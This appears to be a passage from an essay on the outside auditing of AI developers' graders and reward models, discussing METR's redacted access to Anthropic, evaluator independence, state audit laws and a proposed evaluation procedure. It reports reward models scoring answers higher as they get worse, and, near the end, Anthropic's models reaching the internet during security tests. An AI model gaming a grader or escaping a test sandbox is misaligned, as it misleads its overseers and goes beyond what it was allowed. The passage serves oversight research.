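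Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of the terms of its access to Anthropic's information. METR saw scores for unreleased models, sample tasks with rubric answers, records of computing power and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on redacted material.

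Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that mattered most. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the unredacted version.

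METR's conclusion depends on graders of some kind, though METR did not set out to audit Anthropic's. It warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If Anthropic's models have improved less on work that is harder to grade, the scores would overstate their general progress.

The same arrangement makes it unclear how independent such an evaluator can be. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. A company that dislikes one assessment can refuse to take part in the next. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported the section's conclusion, partly because of the size and framing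 of a staff survey. In November it said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. These criticisms show that METR can disagree with a company it depends on, though readers can't tell whether it would have said more without that dependence.

### Independent people and independent standards

An evaluator from another organisation can still judge a grader by the developer's own criteria. METR's main published figure, for example, comes from Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores. An employee of the developer can also apply a standard unrelated to the grader's score.

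| | Developer's own criteria | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | A company selects a policy using the score it trained on | OpenAI's testers feel that the new GPT-4o is slightly off |
| Outsider | An auditor checks whether a company followed its own rubric | Gray Swan tests models on its own scenarios |

The outside auditor in the bottom-left cell can discover that a company applied its rubric carelessly or misreported the results, which the company has reasons to hide. But if the rubric itself rewards cheerful lists of tips for grieving, the auditor will only confirm that the company followed it. The insider in the top-right cell can object to the lists, but works for the people who decide whether to listen to the objection.

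Companies can also test each other's models against their own standards. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, which OpenAI described as the first exercise of its kind. Each company's models faced tests that it had not designed, but neither company examined the graders used to train the other's models.

A standard set by outsiders may not be independent of a developer that funds it. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, and used it to advertise its o3 model. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The problems may still have been a fair test of mathematics, but readers needed to know about the arrangement to judge o3's result.

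### Whether audit duties reach graders

Casper and colleagues observe that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. The laws now taking effect mostly concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". The law defines these risks by harms like more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a reward model that prefers insensitive condolence messages falls far below that threshold.

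New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). An incident report could lead investigators to a faulty grader, but only after something had gone wrong. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

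An audit of a developer's safety framework will cover the developer's graders only if the framework does. Suppose a company promises to test its models for dangerous knowledge of biology before release. An auditor can verify that the company ran the tests and reported the results without examining any reward model. If the framework relied on a grader, such as a model that judges whether an answer contains dangerous instructions, the auditor would have to examine that grader, but the audit still wouldn't cover the reward models used in training.

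The federal arrangements are voluntary. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled them. Whether graders count as internal controls will depend on the standards.

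### Secrets and published tests

A developer can have good reasons to keep a grader private. Competitors could copy it, and anyone who wanted to fool it could practise against it without limit. Sharing it with an evaluator adds another place it could leak from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

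Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk to confidentiality. A developer can let auditors run any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the weights. It can also give them a mock version of the system for developing tests, which the developer then runs on the real one. Or auditors can work on site, as more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries do at nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Financial auditors face similar problems and handle them with contracts, training and legal penalties. Given these precedents, confidentiality is a better argument for supervised access than for no access.

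If evaluators publish their test items, developers can train graders and policies on them, deliberately or by accident, but if they keep the items private, nobody else can check whether the gold labels are right. They can compromise by publishing a random half of the items and hiding the rest. Suppose each half has 400 items, and a reward model scores 85% on the published half and 72% on the hidden half. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, and the reward model has probably learned the published items.

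The evaluator can also publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden half, a short code calculated from its items. Altering any item would change the code, so when the evaluator later releases the items, readers can recalculate the code to confirm that nothing was altered. Developers can then train on the released items, so the next evaluation will need new ones.

### A procedure for an outside evaluation

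An outside evaluation should begin with the developer stating what the grader is for, because a critic can't show that the grader has failed without knowing its task. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a suitable document in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. A *reward report* records what a system is optimised for, why its designers chose that goal, what they assumed, how they evaluate the system and what they have changed since. The designers keep updating it, because a system that learns can change the setting in which people use it. For condolence messages, the company might write that its reward model should favour what bereaved relatives find clear and kind, and that it assumes contractors can judge this on their behalf. An outsider can test that assumption by asking bereaved people. But the report is only the developer's account, and the evaluator should be free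 to argue that the purpose itself is bad.

Next, before seeing any scores, the evaluator should register some criteria, the test items, the method of analysis and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise the evaluator could try many criteria and report only those that made the grader look worst, just as a company could choose the most flattering ones. The evaluator should also announce the evaluation at this stage. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their private information. If companies with embarrassing results withdraw and nobody knows they took part, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

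The registered criteria will miss faults nobody has thought of, so part of the evaluation should be an open-ended search. Evaluators can read answers with surprising scores, edit them to see what changes the score, and look for high-scoring answers that don't do the task. A broad search also produces false alarms. If the evaluators examine 200 features of answers that make no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a bias by chance, about 10 will. Retesting those 10 on new answers should leave an average of 0.5. The published results should therefore separate the faults that survived a retest from those that didn't.

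The evaluator also needs to test the policy's own answers, since a reward model that does well on an audit set may still give high scores to bad answers once a policy is trained against it. If the developer won't share the trained policy, the evaluator can do a short training run or use best-of-N selection. Suppose the evaluator shows readers 500 unlabelled pairs of messages, each with one from before training and one from after. The reward model scores the later message higher in 90% of pairs, but readers prefer it in only 44%. The standard error on the readers' figure is about 2.2 points, so their preference for the earlier messages is unlikely to be chance. Training has raised the score while making the messages worse for these readers.

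Evaluators should publish their disagreements along with the average. If 40% of readers would defend a verdict that 60% reject, a single gold label would hide how contestable the criticism is. Evaluators may also disagree with each other, as some of METR's staff did about Anthropic's rate of progress. If they publish their reasons, readers can see whether a dispute is about facts, which more evidence could settle, or about what a good answer is.

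The developer should have a right of reply before publication, because it may know that the evaluator tested an outdated version, misread the grader's purpose or used prompts the grader was never meant to handle. The evaluator should correct such mistakes and print the rest of the reply beside the findings, but the developer should not be able to veto publication. METR's pilot agreements gave companies no right to approve the final publication, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some reports for approval. If a developer insists on redactions, the evaluator should mark each one and state which conclusions depend on the removed text.

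When evaluators find harmful behaviour in a policy, they may need to look for its cause in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for doing this after serious incidents. Investigators would run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also train versions of a model without parts of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

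Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover problems before it begins. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents. Later, while gathering material to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident.
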